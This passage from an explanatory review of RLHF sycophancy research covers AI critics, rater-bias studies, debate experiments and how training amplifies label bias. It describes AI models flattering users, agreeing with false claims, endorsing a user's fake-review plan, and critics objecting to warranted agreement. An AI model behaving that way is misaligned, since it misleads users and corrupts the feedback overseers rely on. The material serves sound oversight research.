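The critic objects to 60 of the wrong answers when the user agrees with them and 84 when the user disagrees. This 24-point difference is the critic's agreement bias on wrong answers. On right answers, objections rise from 8 to 20, so a user's disagreement also produces more false criticisms. Some individual changes will be due to chance, because a model's output varies from run to run. To see how many, the developer should repeat the test with the same opinion both times.

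It is less obvious what to show the rater. If the developer keeps only the objections that appear in both runs, the rater sees 58 sound ones and 6 false ones, about the same as the 60 and 8 the critic produces when the user agrees. Keeping every objection that appears in either run gives 86 sound ones and 22 false ones. The developer could also send the 44 answers on which the runs disagree to someone who knows Python. The 14 wrong answers that the critic never questions may reflect blind spots. Another critic might catch those errors, but a third run probably wouldn't.

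For the poem, the developer can run the critic twice, with the user loving the poem in one run and disliking it in the other. There is no answer key for which critique is fairer, but *SWAY* (2026) shows that such comparisons can measure sycophancy without ground-truth labels or an AI judge. The developer could also show raters only the points made in both critiques. The remark that the second verse doesn't rhyme would probably appear in both, but a general complaint about gushing praise might not.

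### Attacking warranted agreement

A critic can be so alert to flattery that it objects whenever an assistant agrees. If told to look for unwarranted concessions, it will tend to find one in version B. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports "systematic overcorrection" by models judging whether code meets its requirements. Access to tools doesn't rule this out. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge verified that all 200 rows of a database had been migrated, but a false warning from a supposed expert still lowered the score it gave from 0.99 to 0.70. An instruction implying that the assistant has probably given in could have a similar effect.

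A critic is also likely to object to polite wording. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) had human-written replies reworded to show first that the writer had listened. Standard indicators of sycophancy then flagged almost every reply as validating or more positive. A critic relying on these indicators would object to "I can see why one loop looks linear" even if a full correction followed.

A test of the critic therefore has to count both kinds of mistake. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha calls the ability to accept right suggestions while resisting wrong ones "correction selectivity". A critic's selectivity could be measured as the share of unwarranted agreement it catches minus the share of warranted agreement it attacks. A critic that objects to everything would score zero. In the invented example, the critic scores 60 − 8 = 52 with a user who agrees, and keeping the objections made in either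 run raises the score to 86 − 22 = 64.

Whether the higher-scoring option is the better choice again depends on how often users are wrong. If users are right in 900 of every 1,000 agreeing answers, keeping every objection raised in either run would give raters 86 sound objections and 198 false ones. The critic's ordinary run would give them 60 sound objections and 72 false ones.

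## Do raters reward agreement because they miss the error or because they like the answer?

The rater of version A may choose "yes, linear" because they didn't notice the search through the list, or because they noticed it and still prefer the friendlier reply. A critique that points out the search tells the rater something new only in the first case. People who think raters mostly miss errors therefore expect much more from critiques than people who think raters mostly like agreement.

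A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Suppose the user is wrong, and a rater compares an agreeing answer with one that corrects the user. Let *m* be the chance that the rater misses the error. Let *a* be the chance that they choose the agreeing answer if they miss it, and *b* the chance that they choose it even though they have noticed the error. Then:

P(rater chooses the agreeing answer) = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

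A critique works mainly by lowering *m*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cuts *m* from 60% to 20%, and that *a* is 60%. If *b* is 10%, the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer falls from 40% to 20%. If *b* is 50%, it falls only from 56% to 52%. (A critique might also lower *b*, if raters feel awkward about picking an answer whose fault is on the screen.)

The main studies of raters' choices measured the combined effect of missing the error and liking the answer, not each separately, so the evidence for either explanation is indirect. Until recently there was also little of it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* reviewed methods for measuring sycophancy and found no study that measured how people perceive sycophantic answers.

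### What predicts a rater's choice

Sharma and colleagues looked for patterns in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the early Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose as though the request had been their own. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was better written, funnier, more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature scored +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

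P(rater chooses the first answer) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is the score on one feature, each α is that feature's weight in raters' choices, and σ is the function that turns a reward model's scores into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs it hadn't been fitted to. A large reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture much of what such a model can learn from these labels.

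Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of raters' choices. This held when the researchers left out a different sixth of the data each time and when they removed one feature at a time from the regression. In some of these reruns, an authoritative tone predicted choices better. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to about 56% with everything else equal.

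Raters also favoured truthful answers. The two preferences conflict in version A, where the agreeing reply matches the user's belief but the correcting reply is more truthful. If the two preferences had equal weight, the choice would depend on something else, such as which reply was better written.

The regression can't separate raters who missed an error from raters who liked the answer. It treats agreement in version A and version B as the same feature, and relies on GPT-4's judgement of truthfulness to tell them apart. If GPT-4 and the rater both overlooked a falsehood, the rater's mistake would look like a preference for agreement.

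### Peaches and irrational numbers

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the user was wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast about health fads, and the rest from GPT-4. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as possible, the researchers had a model write 4,096 of them and used a reward model to pick the best.

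Five crowdworkers compared each pair. None of them was the user who held the belief, and they could not check facts online or elsewhere. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The easiest group included the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest included the beliefs that Georgia grows more peaches than any other American state (California does) and that multiplying two irrational numbers always gives an irrational number.

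This pattern fits raters who miss errors. Raters should like seeing a stranger agreed with about equally whether the misconception is easy or hard, but they are more likely to recognise an easy one as false. If raters are missing errors, a critique could help a good deal. For example, to show that two irrational numbers can have a rational product, a critique could point out that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it exactly, but √2 × √2 = 2. A rater can check this in seconds and needs no other mathematics to choose correctly.

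Some of these raters may have held the misconception themselves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses the term "self-agreement" for a rater favouring the answer that matches their own belief, which here is also the user's. Such a rater has missed the error, so a critique can give them new information, but it also has to persuade them that their belief is wrong. The paper conjectures that self-agreement makes labels more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is certain to share the user's view.

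The experiment has other limits. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions' difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave each of being true. A critic built from Claude 2 would therefore have been least reliable on the questions where raters most needed it, though a newer model should do better. Raters with a search engine would have caught some of the errors without a critic. The researchers describe their set of misconceptions as a proof of concept and admit that a few may be true.

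The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human labels, scored the same answers along with a third kind that corrected the user without giving reasons. It scored the agreeing answer above this bare correction 95% of the time. The agreeing answer usually scored below the correction with an explanation, and even on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher only 45% of the time. Much of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for answers that give reasons. A fair test of raters has to compare an agreeing answer with a correction that is about as detailed.

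One result suggests that missing errors was only part of the problem, at least for the reward model. When the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same model favoured sycophantic answers less. Its scores could reflect the truth better than they normally did, so it resembled a rater who sees the error but gives it too little weight.

### Sorting the choices by whether the user was right

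In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta returned to the preference data and dealt with the regression's main gap, which was that it did not distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement. Their grader first labels the user's claim, then scores the response from 0 to 6. The scale runs from a strong challenge, through neutrality and the omission of a relevant objection, to explicit endorsement.

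The grader matched the majority view of three researchers 92% of the time, after the researchers had discussed the cases on which they differed. It also matched five experts 93% of the time on examples kept out of its instructions, but that comparison covered only whether a response agreed inappropriately, yes or no. It therefore gives less assurance about the seven-step scale, which the main results use. Two other AI graders gave results in the same direction, although all of the graders could share a blind spot.

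The researchers applied the grader to three public datasets, keeping only conversations in which the user made some claim. Their main measure was a margin:

margin = share of pairs in which the chosen answer is more agreeable − share in which it is less agreeable

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that the request was theirs | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
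| Chatbot Arena | Users voting on replies to their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Without the ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is fairly close to the 56% that the regression implies for its strongest features, even though the two methods differ. So the two research teams mostly agree about the size of the effect but disagree about how much of it is a mistake.

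| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or personal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or personal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The margin was often largest where the user was right. Raters who prefer agreement in cases like version B are choosing well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that assistants learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

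Chatbot Arena doesn't fit that conclusion so well. When users there made invalid moral claims, the margin was +23.4 points, higher than for their valid claims. In one moral case from the researchers' own collection, a user's landlord ignored black mould for six months, and the user plans to ruin his ratings from several accounts. A sycophantic reply tells the user that they would just be sharing what happened. A better one sympathises but distinguishes an honest warning from fake reviews.

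The +23.4 margin is uncertain. The researchers report any category with more than 100 examples, and with only 100, sampling error alone could move the margin by about 13 points in either direction, though it would still be positive.

The difference between +23.4 and −2.3 might mean that people reward agreement more when the claim is their own. The results at different levels of possible harm also fit this explanation. As the possible harm rose from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers only imagined being the user. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so a more agreeable answer may also be better in some other way. Three of the Meta researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with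 the best result. Its annotators may have paid more attention to values because the project was about values.

None of the categories highlighted in the study covers false factual claims, such as the user's claim about version A. The misconception experiment is still better evidence about such claims.

### People judging answers about themselves

The strongest evidence that people like being agreed with also comes from moral disputes. In the *Science* paper *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people.

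In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person in a dispute from a Reddit forum. The forum's members had judged that person to be in the wrong, but the participants didn't know this. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed the person's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. The judges in all three were end users or people playing the part of one, not third parties. Each rated a single reply or conversation, whereas a paid rater would compare two.

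Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. These replies left them more convinced they had been right (by 25% among those discussing a real conflict) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 10%).

Friendly wording doesn't seem to explain the ratings. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from the verdict, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how participants rated quality, but the verdict did. This doesn't isolate a liking for praise, because the alternative was always a reply that disapproved of what the person had done, and some of the gap may be a dislike of being told off. The researchers didn't include a reply with a neutral verdict for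 comparison, and found that people often read such replies as mild approval.

Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", so it would also be wrong to conclude that they recognised the flattery and chose it anyway. The sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's side of the dispute, an omission that a critique could point out. Missing a flaw and liking an answer are hard to separate even here, because a person who enjoys a reply has less reason to look for what it leaves out. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether pointing out the omission would change anyone's rating.

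Some companies ask raters to put themselves in the user's place, which could bias the ratings if imagining a dispute is enough to make people prefer agreement. Participants who imagined the dispute favoured the sycophantic reply by an estimated 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.46 for people discussing their own conflict. These results give no sign that role-playing weakens the preference, though the comparison is loose because reading a single reply differs from having a conversation. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who were also playing the user, had a margin of only 3.4 points on invalid moral claims, so the effect may not carry over to ordinary rating work.

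In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a Duke University study, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with an assistant, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, another was told to be strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no such instructions.

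On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective assistant 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They rated the objective assistant 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. These questions have no answer key, so a missed factual error can hardly explain the lower ratings. Participants disliked either the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it, and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell which from their study design.

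Neither sycophantic version earned significantly higher ratings than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already agreeable. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the assistant to accept wrong answers. The objective version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the baseline 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Because accuracy and approval were measured on different tasks, the results don't show that people prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The judges were end users, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but here they discussed their own opinions.

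The evidence that raters reward agreement because they like the answer comes mostly from people in the user's position, while the evidence that they miss errors comes from outsiders judging facts. Paid raters are usually outsiders, which is a reason to expect critiques to help them more than they help users who click a thumbs up, though no experiment has compared the two groups on the same answers.

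### Which choices a critique could change

Raters of version A are in much the same position as the crowdworkers who judged misconceptions. They have no stake in the claim, the question has a right answer, and those who aren't programmers will probably miss the error. A critique that names the list and explains how Python searches it gives them the knowledge they need to see the error. For version B, the same raters may wonder whether the assistant agreed too quickly, and a critique can help by confirming that the function uses a set and that the user is right.

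In the angry tenant example, raters may reward agreement for either reason. A sympathetic rater may skim past the words "multiple accounts", and a critique can point out that the plan amounts to posting fake reviews. That will change the choice of a rater who hadn't realized this, but not of one who thinks the landlord deserves it.

In the poem example, a critique can correct a rater's mistake about the text, such as missing that the second verse doesn't rhyme. But a rater may know about that verse and still prefer the warmer reply, because the author is nervous and the wedding is tomorrow. This rater understands both replies and has a different view of what the assistant should do. A critique that pushes such a rater towards the sterner reply replaces the rater's taste with the critic's. The Meta figures don't measure how common such choices are, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues say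 their method doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values.

A developer who thinks raters are too fond of kind answers has to change the task or the raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking, before training, whether the labels reward agreement in cases where users need correcting. In the poem example, clearer instructions might help raters more than any critique. "Choose the reply that would best help the author revise" and "choose the reply the author would rather receive tonight" could easily lead to opposite labels, and a rater without instructions has to guess which one the developer wants.

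When a rater reads a sound critique and still chooses the agreeing answer, a developer can also ask whether they accept the criticism. If they don't, a clearer explanation or a test run of the code might convince them. If they do, they have noticed the error and prefer the answer anyway, and the share of raters who do so is an estimate of *b*.

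## Do assisted raters single out unwarranted agreement or mark everything down?

The most direct test of whether critiques help would be to have raters judge answers that agree with the user, both with and without them. Researchers would count separately how often raters mark down agreement with users who are wrong and with users who are right. No published trial appears to have done this, so the evidence is indirect.

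Some studies include part of such a trial. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers altered answers in several ways, including making them more sycophantic, and paid outside raters to judge them. The raters had to justify their verdicts in writing but saw no critiques.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested a much cruder aid than a critique. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These participants trusted the chatbot a little less and thought it less objective than people who saw no banner. A stronger banner, which added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being, also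 lowered participants' ratings of the chatbot's answers. But both banners made little difference to how sure participants were that they had been in the right.

Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the banners would have lowered ratings of a fair one just as much. In the experiments on AI critics, raters gave summaries lower scores after reading critiques, and reviewers accepted some of the faults CriticGPT reported in "flawless" answers, but neither study measured how many good answers people wrongly marked down.

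### Better judgement or a harsher rater

A rater will mark down more sycophantic answers if they get better at recognising them, but also if they simply become harsher with every answer that agrees. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two changes. Call it a hit when a rater marks down unwarranted agreement, as in version A, and a false alarm when they mark down warranted agreement, as in version B. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

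d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the rater tells the two kinds of agreement apart, and is 0 for a rater who can't. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the rater wants before marking an answer down, so a harsher rater has a lower c.

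Here is an invented example with two critics:

| Raters | Unwarranted agreement marked down | Warranted agreement marked down | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| With the first critic | 70% | 12% | 1.70 | 0.33 |
| With the second critic | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Both critics raise the penalty on sycophancy by the same amount, so they would look equally good in a study that included only mistaken users. But only the first improves the raters' judgement. If unaided raters just decided to be stricter, without getting better at telling the cases apart, they would reach 70% hits with about 22% false alarms. Raters with the second critic do worse than that, so they would be better off ignoring its critiques and deciding to be stricter.

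Subtracting one rate from the other would hide the damage, because the gap is 40 points both for unaided raters and for raters with the second critic. A rise from 10% to 30% changes d′ more than a rise from 50% to 70%. But d′ relies on the assumption that the evidence in both kinds of case follows bell curves of equal width. Nobody seems to have checked this for sycophancy, so a trial should report the two raw rates as well as d′.

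The effect on the labels again depends on how often users are wrong. If 100 of every 1,000 agreeing answers are unwarranted, raters with either critic catch 20 more of them than unaided raters. But they also mark down 18 more good answers with the first critic and 180 more with the second.

When raters compare two answers, general harshness doesn't change the preference label, because a rater who takes a point off every answer still prefers the same one. But harshness aimed specifically at agreement does change the label. Here, a hit means preferring the answer that corrects the user when the user is wrong, and a false alarm means preferring a needless correction when the user is right.

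### One persuasive adviser or two opposing ones

The nearest experiments with human judges are tests of debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare this with a lone adviser, who argues for one answer whether or not it is true. (The papers call this "consultancy".)

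Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Each question came with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Human advisers, mostly from New York University's debate team, could read the story and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the advisers and decided when to stop.

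Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with two opposing advisers and 74% of the time with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions. When GPT-4 replaced the advisers, judges were right 78% of the time with two advisers and 80% with one, a difference too small to show that either setup was better.

When GPT-4 argued alone for a wrong answer, judges rejected that answer 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human advisers. But they also rejected 26% of the right answers that GPT-4 argued for. For human advisers, that figure would be about 12% if they argued for each side equally often. So the judges seem to have been harsher on GPT-4, and counting only the wrong answers they rejected would overstate how well they told right from wrong.

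In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions and made their AI advisers more persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time with two opposing advisers, 78% with one, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

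In a separate part of the study, which used AI models as judges, making the advisers more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy when two advisers argued against each other and lowered it when there was only one. That is worrying for ordinary preference training, which rewards an assistant for convincing raters and usually has nobody arguing the other side.

Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where advisers can supply verified evidence, because otherwise the adviser with the wrong answer could make up a different story. In the fact-checking experiments, quotations also helped people without misleading them.

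These judges also usually had no initial view to flatter. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

### An adviser who takes the judge's side

Later experiments used judges who already had an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. They gave an initial verdict, spent three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, then gave a final verdict. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two opposing advisers and fell from 61% to 60% with one.

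The published figures also show how often judges abandoned a verdict that was wrong and how often they abandoned one that was right, which are hits and false alarms of a sort. For the judges with mainstream views, they work out as follows:

| Adviser | Wrong verdicts abandoned | Right verdicts abandoned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, arguing opposite sides | 43% | 13% | 0.94 |
| One, all sessions | 42% | 36% | 0.16 |
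| One, agreeing with the judge | 9% | 9% | 0.03 |
| One, disagreeing with the judge | 78% | 61% | 0.49 |

In these experiments, the lone adviser who agreed with the judge most resembles a sycophantic assistant. Judges with such an adviser hardly ever changed their minds, and were no more likely to do so when they were wrong. Judges whose lone adviser disagreed changed their minds far more often, but many who did had been right at first. A critic that objected to every agreeing answer might affect raters in the same way.

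With two opposing advisers, judges abandoned wrong verdicts about as often as they did with a lone adviser overall, but they abandoned right ones only about a third as often. They had become better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones without becoming more willing to change their minds.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each percentage in the last two rows comes from 40 to 76 sessions, and the same people took part in several. The sceptics were also more discerning than the mainstream judges when they had only one adviser. They abandoned 49% of their wrong verdicts and 25% of their right ones. Their final accuracy was 69% with two advisers and 64% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

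In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the adviser. The 507 human participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of each began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among participants who read a debate on the claim they were judging, and went from 51% to 49% among those with a lone adviser.

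This supports debate less than it first appears to. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its members might have improved just by answering again, and no group answered twice without help to check this. The final scores differ by 9 points, but the percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would be too few to rule out chance as the cause of that difference.

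In the fact-checking studies, by contrast, showing people arguments for both sides did little good. Carro and colleagues mention two results that may help explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate doesn't reliably beat letting judges answer directly when the advisers have no text hidden from the judge to draw on. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helps only when the advisers are better than the judge at classifying answers. If so, a critic would be most useful to a rater who is worse at Python than the critic, but that rater would also be the least able to catch its mistakes.

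### How far an agreeing answer resembles a lone adviser

Michael and colleagues meant the lone adviser to represent the worst that training on human ratings could produce, and gave sycophancy as an early sign of it. Like a dishonest adviser, an assistant that answers "yes, linear" to version A presents only one side and omits the fact that would settle the question. In 52% of judges' wrong decisions with a lone human adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them.

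But the lone adviser took a side at random, so judges who knew that half of its advice was wrong had good reason to be suspicious. A sycophantic assistant takes the user's side, and users are often right, so a rater who was equally suspicious of ordinary conversations would mark down a lot of warranted agreement.

The assistant is also agreeing with someone other than the rater. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the adviser sometimes supported the judge's own view, so the results apply more to end users than to paid raters.

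The rater can see the whole function, too, and usually has a second answer to compare. If one answer is "yes, linear" and the other corrects the user, the rater has already seen both sides once. A critique adds a rebuttal, which may be more valuable than that first look at both sides. Michael and colleagues report that in 25% of the debates judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could expose the other's false claims.

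In a debate, however, the other side can reply. A critic that falsely claims that version B contains a hidden loop normally goes unanswered. If the assistant could reply, it would only have to point out that `known` is a set. The debate experiments therefore support showing raters a critique with a reply more than they support showing the critique alone.

The debate experiments are of little help with the poem, because every question in them had a right answer for the judge to find. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions.

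### A trial that would answer the question

A direct trial would start with matched cases like versions A and B, in which the user makes the same remark but is wrong in one and right in the other. For each version, the rater would choose between an answer that agrees and one that disagrees. Both answers should give reasons and be about equally long and polite.

Existing collections can supply only part of this material. SycoDrift, a set of test messages by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, labels each user's claim as invalid, contested or one of two kinds of unverifiable. None of these labels covers plainly true claims, so the researchers would have to write the version B half themselves.

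They would then randomly assign raters to one of four conditions:

- no critique, but a request to look at the answers a second time
- critiques of both answers by an AI critic
- critiques of both answers by a person who knows the subject
- a deliberately false critique

If raters do better with the AI critiques than after a second look without them, rereading alone can't explain the improvement. The expert human critiques test whether raters can use good criticism, as they could in the 2022 study of summaries. If those critiques don't raise d′ on sycophancy, a better AI critic probably won't either, and raters may be choosing agreement because they like it.

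The false critique measures over-reliance. For version B, it would make the false claim about a hidden loop. For version A, it would criticize the correcting answer, perhaps by claiming that Python searches a list as quickly as a set. All critiques should look alike, and raters shouldn't know who wrote them. People who saw several false critiques in a row might realize the critiques were false and stop reading them, so the safest design is to have each rater judge only one case, as participants did in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

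The trial should include end users as well as outside raters. Researchers can't randomly assign end users to be right or wrong, because a real user has to believe the claim. But they can ask people for their views beforehand and choose claims on which some are right and others wrong. This takes some effort. Rahman and colleagues started with 650 candidates to find their 68 judges.

A study by Naveed and Fain offers a model for testing how users judge feedback on their own work. They had 198 people write two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, and get feedback from an assistant. The researchers disabled pasting so that people would write their own drafts, and an AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 using an English test's guidelines. A trial could show each writer one reply that fits the draft's score and another that praises the draft far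 too highly. It could also include writers whose drafts deserve high praise, to see whether critiques make them distrust that praise.

The quality of an email can't be checked against a correct answer the way a running time can, so the trial would need people to decide which praise is unwarranted. In a small pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, three annotators independently labelled 48 conversations using written criteria. Pairs of annotators agreed on the final label 86% of the time on average. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67.

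An imperfect answer key makes a critic look less useful than it is. In the invented example, the first critic raises d′ from 1.28 to 1.70, a gain of 0.42. If the key mislabeled one case in ten of each kind, the measured gain would be only about 0.31. The people who make the key also shouldn't see the critiques, just as Schroeder and colleagues took their key from annotators who had no AI help. They may still share a preference for agreement, but written criteria make that preference easier to notice and argue about.

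### How many ratings it would take

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hits from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 390 independent ratings per arm, all of cases in which the user is wrong. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 10% to 15% takes about 690 ratings per arm, so a trial just large enough to show that critiques help raters catch more sycophancy can easily miss an increase in false alarms.

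Estimates of d′ are even less certain, because a change in d′ depends on four rates. With 390 ratings behind each rate, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting the first critic's improvement, even though it raises the hit rate by 20 points.

The full design has 32 combinations because it crosses four kinds of help with two kinds of rater, users who are right or wrong, and cases with or without an answer key. At 390 ratings per combination and a dollar or more per rating, the 12,480 ratings alone would cost at least about $12,000. End users would cost more because they have to write something or hold a conversation first.

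These figures assume that every rating is independent. If each rater judges *m* cases, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the researchers need more ratings by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With ten cases per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the number of ratings needed from 390 to about 740. Using the same cases in every arm stops differences in difficulty from distorting the comparison. But with only a few cases, the result may depend on those particular cases, however many people rate them.

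Raters who work under the same conditions can also share a bias, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that checking whether raters agree with one another won't remove it. If everyone who saw critiques worked at the end of a long shift and everyone else worked in the morning, hiring more raters would make the estimate more precise without making it less biased. The researchers should therefore run all four conditions at the same time, with the same instructions and pay. They should also decide in advance how large a rise in false alarms they would accept for a given rise in hits, using an estimate of how often users are right in the conversations they plan to label.

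## Would assisted labels change the trained model, and is the human rater needed?

Assisted labels are worth paying for only if they lead to an assistant that agrees less with users who are wrong. The CriticGPT team didn't train an assistant on such labels, so the argument that they would have this effect is mostly mathematical. It suggests that a small change in raters' choices can cause a much larger change in the assistant, for better or worse.

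### How a small bias grows

Take cases like version A, in which the user is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time without help and 45% of the time with a critique. A reward model that fits these choices exactly turns each percentage *p* into a gap between two scores:

gap = *r*(agreeing answer) − *r*(correcting answer) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

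The gap is +0.20 without critiques and −0.20 with them.

Next, the developer trains the assistant to earn high scores, with the usual KL penalty for drifting from the original model. If *s* is the strength of that penalty and training finds the best possible balance, then:

odds of the agreeing answer after training = odds before × e^(gap/*s*)

When *s* is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by about 2.7 if the raters had no help and by about 0.37 if they had critiques. The effect on the assistant's behavior depends on how often the original model agreed.

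| Original model agrees | After training on unaided labels | After training on assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 5% | 0.7% |
| 30% of the time | 54% | 14% |
| 50% of the time | 73% | 27% |

The bias grows more when the penalty's strength, *s*, is lower. Raters who choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time favour it by odds of 1.22 to 1. Training multiplies the model's odds of giving that answer by the same 1.22 when *s* is 1, and by 1.22⁵, or about 2.7, when *s* is 0.2.

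A developer who provides critiques for only some comparisons will get less of the benefit. If a fifth of the labels are assisted, the raters' average falls only from 55% to 53%, and training still multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by 1.8. In this example, more than half of the labels must be assisted before training makes the assistant less sycophantic than the original model.

Training amplifies the effect of false criticism in the same way. If false criticism reduces how often raters of version B choose "yes, linear" from 55% to 45%, training will push the assistant away from the right answer as strongly as it pushed the assistant away from the wrong one in version A.

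### When a majority of raters is a poor guide

The example gives all agreeing answers one score and all corrections another. Real answers vary more, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a condition that allows for this. Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Then, over the answers that the original model might give to a prompt:

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(*A*, e^(*r*/*s*)) / average of e^(*r*/*s*)

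The covariance is positive if agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards, and training then makes the assistant more sycophantic. It is close to zero if the original model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects, because training then has little variety to select from. When the KL penalty is strong and training changes the model only slightly, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

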